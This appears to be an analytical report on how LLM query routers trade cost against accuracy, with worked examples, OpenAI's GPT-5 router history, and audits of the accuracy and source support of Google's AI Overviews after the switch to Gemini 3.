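*RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) trained a router on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask a question, read answers from two anonymous models and pick a winner. The router estimates the probability that the large model's answer would win. If the probability reaches a threshold, the query goes to the large model, and otherwise to the small one. A lower threshold sends more queries to the large model, which raises quality and cost. The operator can adjust the threshold without retraining the router.

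Predicting a query's difficulty is hard, partly because its length is a poor guide. Elbakoury and colleagues note that "Is this contract valid?" is only four words long but may require legal expertise. Extracting every email address from a long document is easy. Search queries are often only a few words long, so a router that runs before retrieval has little information to use.

Before choosing a model, *VDAR-Router* (2026) generates an analysis of how difficult the query is, then looks up past queries with similar analyses. This may improve the choice, but generating the analysis takes time and money on every query, including easy ones.

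A router should predict how much better the large model would do, rather than just how difficult the query is. If both models would fail, sending the query to the large one wastes money. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (2024) proves that, for a given budget, the best rule is to pick the model with the highest value of *q* − *λc*, where *q* is the predicted quality of the model's answer, *c* is its predicted cost, and *λ* is the amount of quality needed to justify each unit of cost. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a translation router that directly predicts how much the large model would improve the result.

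Elbakoury and colleagues show how much more a router can gain by comparing improvements than by applying a quality threshold. Suppose the large model would raise quality from 0.79 to 0.80 on one type of query and from 0.81 to 1.00 on another. A router that escalates everything below 0.80 sends the first type to the large model and gains 0.01. With the same budget, a router that compares improvements sends the second type and gains 0.19.

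Another problem is that most queries are easy. If 90% of them are, a router that sends everything to the small model classifies 90% correctly but is useless, because it never sends the hard queries to a larger one. Researchers call this routing collapse, and *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) studies it under realistic mixes of queries. *Breaking the Tie* (2026) attributes it to noise in the training data. A model can get a single question right or wrong by luck, so the paper's method groups similar questions and trains the router on how well each model does across each group.

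Operators can also override the router's prediction with fixed rules. According to Elbakoury and colleagues, operators often send medical, legal, financial and security questions to a stronger model even when the wording looks simple, because a wrong answer would do more harm.

### What routing costs

With two models, the expected cost per query is:

C = r + h·L + (1 − h)·S

Here *r* is the cost of running the router, *h* is the share of queries it sends to the large model, and *L* and *S* are the costs of an answer from the large and small models.

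*L* has to be the average cost of the queries that reach the large model. Hard questions often need longer answers and more reasoning tokens, so per-token prices can be misleading. Elbakoury and colleagues consider a large model that costs 25 times as much per token and receives 2% of queries. Routing appears 16.9 times cheaper than using the large model for everything. If those 2% of queries use 100 times as many tokens as the others, routing is only 1.46 times cheaper.

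In this invented example, 10% of queries are hard, the small model costs 1 per answer, the large model costs 8 and the router costs nothing. The router sends four-fifths of the hard queries to the large model, and the remaining hard queries and all the easy ones to the small model. So *h* is 8%, and the average cost per answer is 0.08 × 8 + 0.92 × 1 = 1.56.

Out of 1,000 queries, the old small model answers the 900 easy ones and gets 828 (92%) right. The large model answers 80 hard queries and gets 68 (85%) right. The old small model also answers the 20 hard queries that the router missed and gets 12 (60%) right, for a total of 908 correct answers. The company then releases a new small model that costs 1.5 and gets 94% of easy queries and 80% of hard ones right.

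| Arrangement (invented figures) | Right on easy queries | Right on hard queries | Right overall | Cost per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old small model for everything | 92% | 60% | 88.8% | 1.00 |
| Old small model, with a router to the large one | 92% | 80% | 90.8% | 1.56 |
| New small model for everything | 94% | 80% | 92.6% | 1.50 |
| New small model, with a router to the large one | 94% | 84% | 93.0% | 2.02 |
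| Large model for everything | 95% | 85% | 94.0% | 8.00 |

The new default is both cheaper and more accurate than the old router. The two are equally accurate on hard queries, because the router misses some of them, which lowers its accuracy there from 85% to 80%. The new default is more accurate overall only because it does better on easy queries, which the router never improves. Even a router that caught every hard query would reach only 91.3% accuracy, at a cost of 1.70.

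Using the large model for every query gives the highest accuracy, but it costs more than five times as much as the new default and is only 1.4 percentage points more accurate.

The result depends on the figures. If the new small model were right on only 70% of hard queries and no better than the old one on easy queries, it would get 89.8% right overall, and the router would be one percentage point more accurate at nearly the same cost.

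The router can also err by sending easy queries to the large model. If it did so with a tenth of them, its cost would rise from 1.56 to 2.19, while its accuracy would improve only from 90.8% to 91.1%.

### When a default wins and when routing returns

Escalating a query is worth the money only if the large model is much better at answering it. With the old small model, the gap on hard queries was 25 percentage points. Escalating 80 of them produced 20 more correct answers and cost an extra 560, or 28 per additional correct answer. With the new small model, the gap is 5 points. Escalating the same 80 queries now produces only 4 more correct answers and costs an extra 520, or 130 per additional correct answer. Most companies would probably drop the router at that price.

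A new large model can make routing worthwhile again. If it is right on 95% of hard queries and still costs 8, the gap widens to 15 points and each extra correct answer costs about 43. A company that regularly releases models of both sizes could switch back and forth between routing and a single default, or keep a router permanently and adjust how many queries it sends to the large model. Google's change of default in January 2026 and its use of a newer model for the hardest questions in November would both fit this pattern, but Google has not given cost or accuracy as the reason for either.

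A single default model is also better when the router can't tell hard queries from easy ones. Suppose the small model is right on 90% of queries and the large one on 99%, and the operator wants 98%. Elbakoury and colleagues calculate that if all queries look alike to the router, it has to send 88.9% of them to the large model. Even if the large model costs 25 times as much, routing saves only about 11% compared with using the large model for every query. The router could be perfectly calibrated, correctly predicting a 90% chance of success for the small model on each query, and still be unable to identify the 10% that will fail.

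Routers also need maintenance. *Breaking the Tie* acknowledges that its router has to be updated whenever a new model arrives, and Elbakoury and colleagues note that the best threshold changes with the price gap. But Ong and colleagues found that their routers still worked well on two new pairs of models without retraining, which suggests that the routers had learned something general about which questions are hard. Still, a default avoids this work, which matters to a company that releases new models as often as Google did in 2026.

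### How well routers do in tests

In early work, Chen and colleagues reported that their cascade could match the best single model at up to 98% lower cost. Ong and colleagues paired GPT-4 with Mixtral 8x7B, a much cheaper model, and tested their routers on MT Bench, a set of 160 open-ended questions. Their best router reached 95% of GPT-4's score while sending only 13.4% of the questions to GPT-4. Random routing would have had to send about 49% to reach the same score.

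But 95% of GPT-4's score is less impressive than it sounds. By Ong and colleagues' definition, the router had closed half the gap between the two models, so Mixtral alone must have scored about 89% of what GPT-4 did. A small drop in score can also mean a large rise in errors. Elbakoury and colleagues point out that if a model is right 99% of the time, keeping 95% of that score means the error rate rises from 1% to 5.95%.

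The same approach saved less on questions with definite answers. To close half the gap, the best routers had to send GPT-4 about 35% of questions on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and about 34% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Routers trained only on Chatbot Arena votes did little better than chance on either test. Adding about 1,500 exam questions to the training data helped considerably on MMLU. So a router needs training data that resembles the queries it will receive. Google has plenty of real searches to train on, though it would still have to judge the answers.

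*LLMRank* (2025) reports a router that was nearly 12 times cheaper than GPT-4 with only 1.8% lower quality. But it was compared with an old, expensive version of GPT-4, and switching to a newer small model might have saved as much without a router.

More recent comparisons show smaller gains. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested routers on 13 leading models and compared them with GPT-5, the best single model in the group. The best routers were up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5, or matched it at up to 31.7% lower cost. Several did worse than GPT-5, including OpenRouter's commercial router, which was 24.7% less accurate, although it chose from its own list of models, so the comparison was not quite like for like. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* reports a similar saving of about 30% for Amazon's commercial router, which chooses among models of the same family.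 Amazon's router is probably the closest of these to Google's, since Google also chooses among its own models.

Routers seem to learn mainly which model is good at which subject. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists average scores on the same benchmark for a group of small models. The best single model scored 68.0 and the best router scored 71.9. Using the best model for each test would have scored 73.1. An oracle, an imaginary router that always picks a model with the right answer if there is one, would have scored 91.6.

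In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks and found the same pattern. On average, the top five methods were within 0.22 percentage points of each other, and even the best were 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. One of the top methods just looks up the most similar past queries and picks the model that did best on them. Training on more than ten times as much data, with larger and better-adapted models for reading the queries, improved accuracy by only 1.24 points on average.

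Most of the remaining errors came from hard queries, which Lu and colleagues define as those only a few of the models get right. These made up between 8.5% and 43.2% of each benchmark but accounted for 53.3% to 80.7% of the gap to the oracle. This is a problem for routing, because routers are supposed to handle hard queries well. Lu and colleagues suggest letting routers see part of a model's attempt before they choose, which would make them more like cascades.

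Google's task may be easier than these results suggest. An oracle has to find the one model that happens to be right, sometimes among many similar ones, while Google mostly has to decide whether a question needs a larger or newer model. A rough guess may be good enough for that. None of these tests used Google's models or real searches, so they don't measure how well its router works.

### OpenAI's GPT-5 router

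The best-known public test of routing began on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones and a router that chooses between them. The router considers the type of conversation, its complexity, whether the answer needs tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained it continuously on when users switched models, which answers they preferred and which answers were correct. OpenAI saw the router as temporary and planned to combine the two models into one "in the near future".

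After GPT-5 launched, developers complained of worse performance, and many people blamed the router, Fortune (2025) reported. Many users had thought GPT-5 was a single model and were surprised to learn that some of their questions went to a weaker one. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*, OpenAI soon let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", although its chief executive, Sam Altman, expected most people to prefer "Auto".

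In September, OpenAI began testing routing for a different purpose. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that the system might switch to a more careful model when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics. The system chose a model for each message, so the model could change mid-conversation.

On 11 December, OpenAI stopped automatically routing questions to the reasoning model for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported that these users now got GPT-5.2 Instant by default and had to select "Thinking" themselves. OpenAI's release note, quoted in Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default*, gave the reason as "to maximise choice". Gizmodo's explanation, that OpenAI was cutting costs, is more convincing, because users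 could already choose "Thinking" and removing the router meant that the expensive model answered only when someone asked for it. OpenAI also kept automatic switching for customers on its more expensive plans, who still had it as an option in their settings in March 2026, according to Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026).

By October 2026, OpenAI's default model was GPT-6 Sol for paying subscribers and GPT-6 Luna for free and Go users (News Wire's *OpenAI brings GPT-6 to free ChatGPT users in New Zealand* (2026)). But OpenAI still used larger models for hard questions. In September, OpenAI (2026) announced that ChatGPT's voice feature could use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra when it needed to search or reason through something harder.

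The lessons from ChatGPT's router apply only partly to AI Overviews. Many ChatGPT users noticed the router because they knew the older models well and had long conversations with them. Someone who reads an AI Overview for a few seconds is much less likely to notice which model wrote it. ChatGPT users can also correct a bad routing choice by selecting another model, and OpenAI can learn from this. AI Overviews have no model menu. A user who gets a weak answer can continue in AI Mode or scroll down to the links, but Google can't clearly tell from either action that its router made a mistake.

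### Consistency between similar queries

A router with a threshold can treat nearly identical queries differently. Someone who searches for "tax on a gift from abroad" might get the small model, while someone who asks "do I pay tax on a gift from my uncle in Canada" gets the large one. If the models disagree, the two people get different answers to essentially the same question.

Changing the router can also change many answers with little effect on average accuracy. When Lu and colleagues compared pairs of leading routers, some pairs chose different models for up to 70% of queries, but accuracy typically differed by only 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points. Each router got some queries right that the other got wrong, and these differences nearly cancelled out. Routers would probably disagree less often with only two models to choose from.

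A single default removes this source of inconsistency but not the others. A language model can give different answers to the same question, and an AI Overview also depends on which pages Google retrieves. Storing answers would reduce both kinds of variation. Chen and colleagues suggested that a search engine could save an answer and reuse it for similar queries, which would also cut costs.

### Auditing a routed service

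Even the company running a router can misjudge how well it works. In *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails*, Hu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) simulated an operator who sets a maximum error rate and a minimum share of queries to answer, then picks the cheapest router that meets both requirements in testing. In 32.22% of cases, that router failed at least one requirement on new queries, missing by an average of 3.15 percentage points.

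Some routers pass a test by luck, and an operator who chooses the cheapest is more likely to pick one of them. Requiring a safety margin reduces this risk. When Hu and colleagues accepted only routers that beat both requirements by 10 percentage points, the failure rate fell to 1.78%, but the operator found an acceptable router in 86% of cases instead of 92%.

A good average can also hide serious failures. Elbakoury and colleagues imagine a small model that answers 99% of queries correctly but is always wrong about one kind of medication question. A router that sends every query to this model would still meet a 99% accuracy target. To catch such failures, an auditor has to measure accuracy separately for each important group of queries.

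Outside auditors have a harder job because they cannot see which model wrote an answer or how often the router escalates. Random samples also contain few hard queries, so the router's effect on accuracy is difficult to detect. In the invented example, adding the router raises overall accuracy from 88.8% to 90.8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor would need about 3,600 random queries with the router and another 3,600 without it. On hard queries alone, accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, so about 80 queries for each system would be enough. But the auditor would have to decide which queries are hard, and Google's router might classify them differently.

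## Did the switch make answers more accurate and better supported?

AI Overviews probably became somewhat more accurate after Google made Gemini 3 the default, but the passages they linked to supported less of their text. Both findings come mainly from one test that the AI startup Oumi ran for The New York Times in October 2025 and again in February 2026. The evidence on support covers only 158 questions and is narrower than the evidence on accuracy.

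The newspaper published the results in April 2026, in an article that the Miami Herald also ran as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* It reported that accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, while the share of correct answers that were "ungrounded" (not fully supported by the linked websites) rose from 37% to 56%. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), Oumi's own account, gives more detailed figures, some of which change how the newspaper's percentages should be read.

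### How Oumi ran the test

Oumi took its questions from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024 for testing language models. Each has a single answer that should not change over time, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. According to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), human annotators wrote each question and kept it only if at least one of four attempts by OpenAI's models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. A second annotator then answered the question independently, and OpenAI dropped it if the two people disagreed.

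Oumi's software entered each question into Google through an automated browser, expanded the AI Overview and took a screenshot, which another program converted to text. The software also downloaded the cited pages. Many links in AI Overviews open a page at a particular passage, known as a text fragment. Oumi kept an answer only if all its links did this and the software could find every passage. If no AI Overview appeared or a cited page would not load, the software retried up to several times, waiting a minute before each attempt.

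Two language models then judged the answers. GPT-5 decided whether each one was correct by comparing it with SimpleQA's reference answer. HallOumi++, an unreleased model from Oumi, checked every claim in the answer against the cited passages. People checked a small sample of these judgments by hand. Webb calls the correctness judge GPT-4 in the passage about hand checks, probably by mistake, since it is GPT-5 in both the description of the method and its diagram.

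The two judges looked at different amounts of text. GPT-5 graded only the part that answered the question, so an answer it marked correct could still contain mistakes elsewhere. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions an answer that gave the baseball player Dick Drago's correct age at death but the wrong date. If the question asked only for his age, GPT-5 would have marked that answer correct.

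A fully supported answer can also be false if its source is false. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post about a made-up hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota, which he claimed to have won. A day later, Google listed him first among tech journalists known for competitive eating and cited his victory. Checking whether a source supported that claim would not have revealed the error, because his blog post did support it.

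### What Oumi found

In February, 1,609 answers met Oumi's requirements. They divided as follows:

| Result in February 2026 | Answers | Share of 1,609 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with every claim supported | 630 | 39% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 842 | 52% |
| Incorrect | 137 | 9% |

Webb calls only the first group "trustworthy". By that definition, 61% of the answers were untrustworthy, more than the 50% in the post's title.

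The results look better claim by claim. The 1,609 answers contained 4,876 claims, about three each, and the cited passages supported 67% of the claims. A single unsupported claim was enough to keep an answer out of the first group. Unsupported claims made up roughly half of the claims in incorrect answers, compared with a little under a third in correct ones.

The errors the newspaper described had at least two causes. Some came from poor sources. Google gave 1987 instead of 1986 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, and linked to an undated Facebook page, a travel blog that was vague about the date and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. In other cases the source was fine but the model misread it. Google linked to the website of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, which lists Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but reported no record of his induction. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are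 correct nine out of ten times, study finds* gives a similar example, in which Google found the right tourism website but named the wrong river to the west of Goldsboro, North Carolina. A better model should misread fewer sources. It can do less about poor ones, though it may be better at noticing when they conflict.

To compare the two models, Oumi used only the 158 questions that had produced usable answers in both rounds:

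| Result on the same 158 questions | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 89% | 94% |
| Correct, with every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |

Webb and the newspaper both call the October system "Gemini 2". It was probably Gemini 2.5, which was still Google's best model when the test began, according to an Ars Technica passage quoted in Slashdot's *Testing Suggests Google's AI Overviews Tells Millions of Lies Per Hour* (2026).

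The newspaper's four percentages therefore come from samples of very different sizes. Its 37% and 56% match the table of 158 questions. Its 91% matches the larger February sample, and its 85% does not appear in any of Webb's tables. Only a little over a third of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions gave Oumi a usable answer in February, but the article described each round as an analysis of 4,326 searches, so a reader would naturally assume that all four figures were based on thousands of answers.

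The newspaper also seems to have used the wrong denominator for the ungrounded answers. It presented 37% and 56% as shares of the correct answers, but in Webb's table they are shares of all 158 answers. Grounded and ungrounded correct answers together make up the total share of correct answers (52% + 37% = 89% in October and 38% + 56% = 94% in February). Ungrounded answers were therefore about 42% of correct answers in October (37/89) and about 60% in February (56/94). In the larger February sample, they were 57% of correct answers (842 of 1,472).

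This mistake makes little difference to the size of the rise, which is 18 points instead of 19. Some later coverage distorted the finding more seriously. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) described ungrounded answers as citing sources that did not support what they asserted. But Oumi counted an answer as ungrounded even if the sources supported everything in it except one minor detail.

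### How much could be chance?

A rise from 89% to 94% on 158 questions amounts to about eight more correct answers. If the two rounds are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.89 × 0.11/158 + 0.94 × 0.06/158) ≈ 0.031

The 5-point gain has a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to +11 points. Even if the two systems were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in nine.

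The share of answers that were correct and fully supported fell by 14 points. The same calculation gives a standard error of 5.5 points and an interval from about 3 to 25 points, so the fall could be slight or severe. It is probably real, because chance alone would produce a fall of 14 points or more only about one time in 90.

Both rounds used the same questions, so a better calculation would compare the results question by question. The gain in accuracy would look firmer if most of the nine or ten questions answered wrongly in February had also been answered wrongly in October, because then nearly all the changes would have been improvements. Oumi has not published how many questions were answered wrongly in both rounds.

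The larger samples make the accuracy gain more convincing. Webb does not say how many October answers were usable, but if the usable answers in each round were a random selection, an overlap of 158 implies about 425 in October. Even with a sample that small, chance would rarely produce a rise from 85% to 91%. But most of the questions in the two samples would then have been different, and the October ones may have been harder. The 158 shared questions seem to have been easier than the rest, since accuracy on them was higher in both rounds. The most likely explanation for all these figures is a real improvement of a few percentage points on this type of question.

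These calculations account only for chance variation in which questions and answers were sampled, not for mistakes by the judges or any bias in how Oumi selected answers.

### Google's objections

Ned Adriance, a Google spokesperson, said the study had "serious holes" and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". Google also objected that SimpleQA contains errors, and said it preferred SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 questions that its own researchers had selected from the original and corrected.

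SimpleQA contains errors. Wei and colleagues had a third annotator answer 1,000 of the questions and found real faults in 28, such as ambiguous wording or reputable sources that disagreed. They estimated that about 3% of the whole set was faulty. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found further problems, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. After removing near-duplicates and balancing the topics, they had 1,218 questions left, and they discarded 145 of these, or 12%, because the question was ambiguous or the sources could not be reconciled. The faulty share of the full set is probably lower than 12%, because at several steps they had favoured questions that leading models got wrong, and models are especially likely to be marked wrong when the reference answer is itself wrong.

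Some of the 9% of answers that Oumi counted as incorrect were probably right. If 3% of the reference answers are wrong and Google answered all of those questions correctly, the true error rate would be closer to 6%. But the test had the same faults in October and February, so they do not explain why accuracy rose.

Webb replied, correctly, that Gemini models' scores on the two versions of the test are within about 3% of each other. This does not show that the errors are harmless, because Haas and colleagues made two changes whose effects nearly cancelled out. They removed faulty questions, which raised scores, and questions that all the leading models got right, which lowered them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 55.1 on the original and 55.6 on the new version.

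SimpleQA Verified would not obviously have been a better test of AI Overviews either. Haas and colleagues designed it to measure how accurately a model answers without looking anything up, and they report that models with search tools get nearly everything right. This result also weakens The Decoder's suggestion that SimpleQA exaggerates the error rate because its questions are deliberately difficult. OpenAI selected them to be difficult for a model working from memory, and many should be easy to look up, since Wikipedia was one of the sources for about 3,500 of them. If a model with good search tools can answer almost all such questions, 91% is not a very impressive score.

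Google's objection that the questions are unrepresentative is stronger. SimpleQA consists of questions about single facts, mostly obscure ones, and about a third of the answers are dates. Many people use Google to get advice, compare products or find out what a symptom means. These searches rarely have a single correct answer, so academic researchers have had to audit the responses by other methods. Wei and colleagues themselves leave open whether models that give accurate short answers also give accurate long ones.

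This objection weakens the 91% figure more than it weakens the comparison between October and February. Still, a new model can improve at trivia without improving at advice. OpenAI also published SimpleQA well before Google trained Gemini 3, so the newer model's training data may have included some of the questions and answers. If so, its February score would overstate the improvement for ordinary users.

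Oumi's study also did not test whether people would have found more correct answers by reading ordinary search results, and as The Decoder points out, websites contain errors too.

### Were the unsupported claims really unsupported?

Oumi could not see what Google gave the model. Webb acknowledges that Oumi assumed Gemini had received the linked passages and the titles and addresses of the pages. Gemini may also have read other parts of those pages, or pages that the AI Overview did not cite. If a claim came from the paragraph after the linked passage, HallOumi++ would have marked it as unsupported, even though a user who opened the link could have found it by reading on.

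Oumi's measure is narrower than the newspaper's description, which referred to whole websites. It also depends on which passages Google links to. If Google had started linking to shorter passages between October and February, measured support would have fallen even if the answers had stayed the same.

Google's citations changed around the time of the switch. *Gemini 3 impact on AI Overviews* (Deda, 2026) compared results for 100,000 American search terms before and after it. The average number of sources in the panel beside an AI Overview rose from 11.55 to 15.22, and 42.4% of the domains Google cited in January no longer appeared in February. A bug also left 10.63% of AI Overviews with no sources during the rollout, and Google fixed it in early February.

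Deda attributes the lasting changes to Gemini 3, but this kind of comparison cannot separate the new model's effect from that of other changes Google may have made at the same time. Oumi's test has the same weakness, because Google could have changed how it retrieved pages, selected passages or attached links during the four months between the two rounds. The fall in support is therefore evidence about AI Overviews as a whole, and only indirectly about Gemini 3.

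Oumi's selection of answers may also have affected the results. The more links an answer has, the more likely it is that at least one cannot be traced to a passage, so Oumi's filter favours answers with few links. The newspaper mentions 5,380 cited sources in the analysis, and even if all of them came from the 1,609 February answers, that is only about 3.3 per answer, far below the 15.22 that Deda counted. Part of the gap may come from Deda counting the side panel, where Google could list more pages than it links in the text. But Oumi's sample probably had shorter answers with fewer sources than typical AI Overviews.

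HallOumi++'s reliability is uncertain. In a hand check of 25 accurate AI Overviews, Oumi found no false positives and a false negative rate of about 3%. One error in 25 would be 4%, so Oumi presumably counted individual claims, of which there would have been about 75. Finding no errors of one kind among 75 claims is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 4%. If HallOumi++ wrongly rejected 4% of supported claims, it would fail more than one in ten fully supported answers with three claims. However, a constant error rate would have affected both rounds and would not explain a fall of 14 points.

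Google's researchers have found this kind of judging difficult. In *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi et al., 2025), they compared several language models with human raters on 320 responses. The two models they chose as judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, agreed with the raters on whether a response was supported only 76% and 72% of the time. HallOumi++ may be much better, since Oumi built it for this task, but outsiders cannot check because Oumi has not released it.

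Oumi also has a commercial interest in the result. Webb's post advertises the company's platform for building models like HallOumi, which seem more useful the more unsupported claims Oumi finds in AI Overviews. The numbers may still be right, but this interest is a good reason for someone else to repeat the test.

### Why a stronger model might add unsupported claims

It may seem odd that answers could become more accurate and less well supported at the same time. But Google found the same pattern when it tested its own models. Cheng and colleagues report these scores:

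| Google's test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Answering difficult questions with web search | 63.9% | 83.8% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 63.2% | 76.4% |
| Writing long answers grounded in a supplied document | 74.2% | 69.0% |

In the last of these tests, the model receives a document and must answer a request using only that document. A response fails if any claim lacks support or it does not properly answer the request. Each score has a margin of error of about 2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole 5-point fall.

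The result from Cheng and colleagues is the best evidence that Oumi's finding was not a quirk of HallOumi++. It does not confirm the size of the fall, because the models tested were Pro versions and the default in AI Overviews was probably built on Flash. Cheng and colleagues also gave the models the documents, whereas Google's systems have to find them.

A stronger model may add more claims from memory. In an example from Haas and colleagues, a model asked who governed the Indian state of Assam during a few months of 1949 gave the right name, then added that he had stayed in office until May 1950. Such a detail may be true and useful, but the page that supports the name may not mention it. A model with less stored knowledge has less to add and may stay closer to its sources. Gemini 3 Pro's much higher score on questions answered from memory fits this explanation.

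The answers may also have become longer. If each claim has a 70% chance of being supported, independently of the others, an answer with two claims is fully supported 49% of the time (0.7²) and an answer with three claims 34% of the time (0.7³). One extra claim per answer could therefore produce a fall about as large as the one Oumi measured, even if each claim was as reliable as before. Webb gives the number of claims only for the February answers, so it is impossible to tell whether this happened.

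Another possibility is that Gemini 3 draws more conclusions of its own. A model that reasons well may combine facts from two pages into a statement that appears on neither. A sensible inference of this kind is much less worrying than an invented fact. HallOumi++ can label a claim as "inferred" or "common knowledge" as well as "embellishment" or "lie", but Webb does not report how many claims received each label or which labels counted as unsupported.

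Webb suggests that reasoning itself may be the cause, since others have observed that models built for reasoning hallucinate more. But Oumi uses "hallucination" for any claim missing from the source, whether or not it is true, so its finding that a third of claims were hallucinated does not mean that a third were false. Oumi would have to check the unsupported claims against other sources to find out how many were false, and Webb reports no such check.

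Manos Koukoumidis, Oumi's chief executive, argues that support matters even when an answer is right: "how can you know it is true? How can you check?" Few people seem to check, though. Chandler cites a Pew Research Center survey in which users who saw an AI Overview clicked one of its links only 1% of the time. For most users, then, a gain in accuracy probably matters more than a loss of support. The loss mainly affects people who do check, who may have the most at stake.

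### What does the 28% figure measure?

The newspaper also reported that Google's own analysis of Gemini 3 found it incorrect 28% of the time. It did not name the test, but it was almost certainly SimpleQA Verified. Google announced a score of 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, which leaves 27.9%. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) gives the same score, and 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 28% figure was therefore a published test score, not an internal estimate of how often AI Overviews are wrong.

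It measures how often Gemini 3 Pro fails to answer obscure questions from memory. An AI Overview differs because its model has search results to work from and was probably not Pro. Google told the newspaper that AI Overviews, which draw on search results, were more accurate than Gemini on its own. Chandler nevertheless wrote that, according to Google's data, the model behind AI Overviews gave incorrect information "in 28% of queries", then added that search makes it more accurate.

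The 27.9% may also include questions the model declined to answer, though probably not many. In Google's similar test of factual questions answered from memory, Gemini 3 Pro declined only 1.4% of the time.

### How many wrong answers an hour?

The newspaper applied Oumi's error rate to Google's 5 trillion searches a year and concluded that AI Overviews give tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. TechSpot estimated more than 57 million an hour, which matches an error rate of 10%. Both calculations assume that every search shows an AI Overview. Chandler assumed that half of searches do and estimated 616 million wrong answers a day.

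The result depends heavily on that share. At an error rate of 9%:

| Share of searches with an AI Overview | Wrong answers per hour | Wrong answers per day |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, as the newspaper assumed | 51 million | 1.2 billion |
| 50%, as Chandler assumed | 26 million | 616 million |
| 13.7%, as Xu and colleagues measured on trending searches | 7 million | 169 million |

The Ars Technica passage that Slashdot quotes puts the number of errors at tens of millions a day instead of an hour. This is probably a slip, because the same passage mentions hundreds of thousands every minute, which would be well over 100 million a day.

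Every row of the table also applies an error rate from obscure trivia questions to all searches that show an AI Overview. The true rate could be lower, because many people search for common facts that are easy to find, or higher, because advice is harder to get right than a date. Oumi's test doesn't show which. In that test, a wrong opening date for a museum also counts the same as a mistake that could hurt someone.

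## How reliable are AI Overviews on everyday and medical searches?

In spring 2026, cited pages supported about 89% of the claims in AI Overviews for trending American searches. On difficult medical questions that September, AI Overviews earned only about half of the available accuracy points under doctors' criteria, mostly because they left out information. Both figures come from academic audits that used much more varied searches than Oumi's trivia questions. Neither audit tested the older model, so they cannot show whether Gemini 3 made answers better or worse.

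### What the audits searched for, and when

Xu and colleagues collected the searches that Google Trends listed for the United States under 19 topics, every day from 13 March to 21 April 2026. Their software entered each search in a fresh browser without a Google account, so it could not have received answers reserved for subscribers.

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) used 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI released for testing chatbots. Doctors wrote marking criteria for each conversation. The median question was 31 words long, and many questions combined several messages, so they were longer and harder than most health searches. But the main results barely changed when the researchers limited the audit to 1,714 single messages of 44 words or fewer.

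*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared the sources of AI Overviews with ordinary results on 11,500 queries. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examined answers to 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care.

| Audit | Dates of the searches | Model that probably answered |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 8–9 April 2025 | Gemini 2.0 or older |
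| Grossman and colleagues | 7–8 December 2025 | Gemini 2.5 |
| Xu and colleagues | 13 March–21 April 2026 | Gemini 3 default, probably Flash |
| Agnoli and colleagues | 16–18 September 2026 | Gemini 3 or a later model |

The September audit is the hardest to match to a specific model. By then Google was routing Search queries among several models, so different models may have answered different medical questions.

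Both 2026 collections also predate Google's use of Gemini 4 Hydrogen for the hardest questions. Long medical questions could plausibly go to that model, so the September results may already be out of date for them.

### Which searches got an AI Overview

Xu and colleagues found AI Overviews on 13.7% of trending searches, but the rate varied widely by topic: it was 3.5% in beauty and fashion and 39.9% in science. The rate for politics was only 7.5%, which seems to fit Google's stated caution about sensitive topics. However, Grossman and colleagues found AI Overviews on 93.8% of the political queries in their audit. The results may differ because trending political searches mostly concern breaking news, for which Google says it tries not to show AI Overviews, while questions about long-standing issues get answers.

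Grossman and colleagues found an AI Overview on 51.5% of 5,000 real searches from ORCAS, a public collection of Bing queries. ORCAS is closer to a typical mix of searches than a list of trending ones, but 51.5% still isn't the share of all Google searches that show an AI Overview. Besides coming from Bing, ORCAS lists each distinct query once, regardless of how many times people typed it.

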